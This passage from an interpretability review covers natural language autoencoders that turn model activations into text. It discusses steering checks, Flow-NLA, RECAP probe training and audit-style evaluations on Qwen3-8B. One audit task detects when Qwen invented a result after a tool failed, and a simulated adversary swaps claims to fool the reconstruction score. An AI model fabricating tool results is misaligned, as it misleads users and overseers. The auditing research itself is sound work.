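| Rebuild the activation from the text | Yes, for the text as a whole but not for each claim | No | No |
| Change one claim and rebuild | Only whether the reconstructor uses that claim | No | No |
| Compare claims with the input text | No | Only for claims about the input | No |
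| Read the activation with an independent probe | Yes, for what the probe was trained to detect | Only for claims about those same things | No |
| Edit the text and steer the model with the difference | Partly | Partly, if the model changes as the description implies | Partly |

Steering gives the strongest evidence, but it shows only that pushing the activation in a certain direction can change the answer. The model might still have written "rabbit" for some other reason, such as the mention of a carrot. Removing the supposed plan and checking whether the rhyme disappears would be a more direct test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to this when they replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the "mouse" description. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, possibly because the plan matters more at another layer or is spread over several tokens. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the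 replacement consistently produced "mouse" at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

Šekrst and Geld suggest printing the part of a description that identifies the activation separately from the part that explains what the activation does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They also suggest using the edit-and-steer procedure routinely. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. If the reconstruction does change, the researcher can steer the model and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

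### Rewarding more than the best single guess

Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas the rate stayed flat in the original study. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two studies used different models and judging methods. In one example, the source text was about Jonn Hart, whose real name it gave as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was about somebody's real name, but the names in it were wrong: "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

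They trace part of the problem to the reconstructor making a single guess. For example, an activation might be equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If it points right, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the options. But the average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess has the same expected error as before, and the verbalizer gets no reward.

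Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter. The verbalizer earns its reward for how much its text helps across many levels of noise. With classification accuracy as the measure of usefulness, the results were:

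| Target model | Training | Classification accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single guess | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Single guess | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Single guess | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
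| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA mostly prevents the descriptions from getting worse during training, and well over half of their claims still lack support. The measure of support compares claims with the source text, so a true report that the model is planning to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported because the word isn't in the text yet. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that support from the source text is not the same as an accurate account of the model's computation.

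### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to a layer of the target model and trains them together with it:

loss = L(predicting text) + w L(classifiers)

The classifiers must recover chosen facts from the activations, such as whether certain words occurred recently, and *w* sets how much this counts in training. The model therefore learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple probe can read. Dingeto then discards the classifiers and tests the model with newly trained probes, in case the model and the classifiers have merely adapted to each other.

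In the artificial texts, new verbalizers described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, Dingeto chose 64 words. New probes ranked texts containing a chosen word above texts without it 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for an ordinarily trained model. Any decline in text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. Verbalizers benefited less. Only 44% of the words they reported were in the text, though this was up from 6% for the ordinary model.

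Using the verbalizer to generate claims and a probe to check them therefore works better. The probe ranked true claims above false ones 96.5% of the time with RECAP and 82.3% without. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who swapped true words in a description for false ones, choosing the swap that kept the reconstruction score highest. The probe still ranked true claims above these false ones 95.2% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than guessing without it (50.8%).

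This is the only repair that checks individual claims against the activation. But it covers only facts chosen in advance, and RECAP gave no advantage on other words. It also has to be part of training, so it can't help explain an existing model. And it doesn't show whether the model uses the facts. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model made almost no use of them even though they were present and readable.

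### More layers and tests based on auditing

A single activation may not contain what an auditor wants to know. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) supplied the verbalizer with activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, plus a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. The reconstructor still had to rebuild only the layer 24 activation. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

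They evaluated the descriptions on tasks that resemble an audit. One task was to work out something Qwen3-8B doesn't readily report, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so the essay did contain the information. Another task was to detect when Qwen had invented a result after a tool failed.

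The combined changes improved most scores, including the accuracy of claims about the text, but more training did not always help. Across 12 runs of 500 rounds, every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, some kept improving, but the scores for naming a method Qwen might have used to solve a mathematics problem and for dating a passage from a book fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. In a version that received 12 neighbouring activations directly, the descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

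One task comes close to testing causal role. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice examples in which a black square marked the correct option, then answered a question in which the square marked a wrong one. The researchers removed the square to find out whether it had caused Qwen's mistake, then had a language model judge this from the description alone. Neither the new inputs nor training beyond the first 100 rounds improved the score. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. That would also fit Karvonen and colleagues' finding that these autoencoders did not improve predictions about prompt edits.
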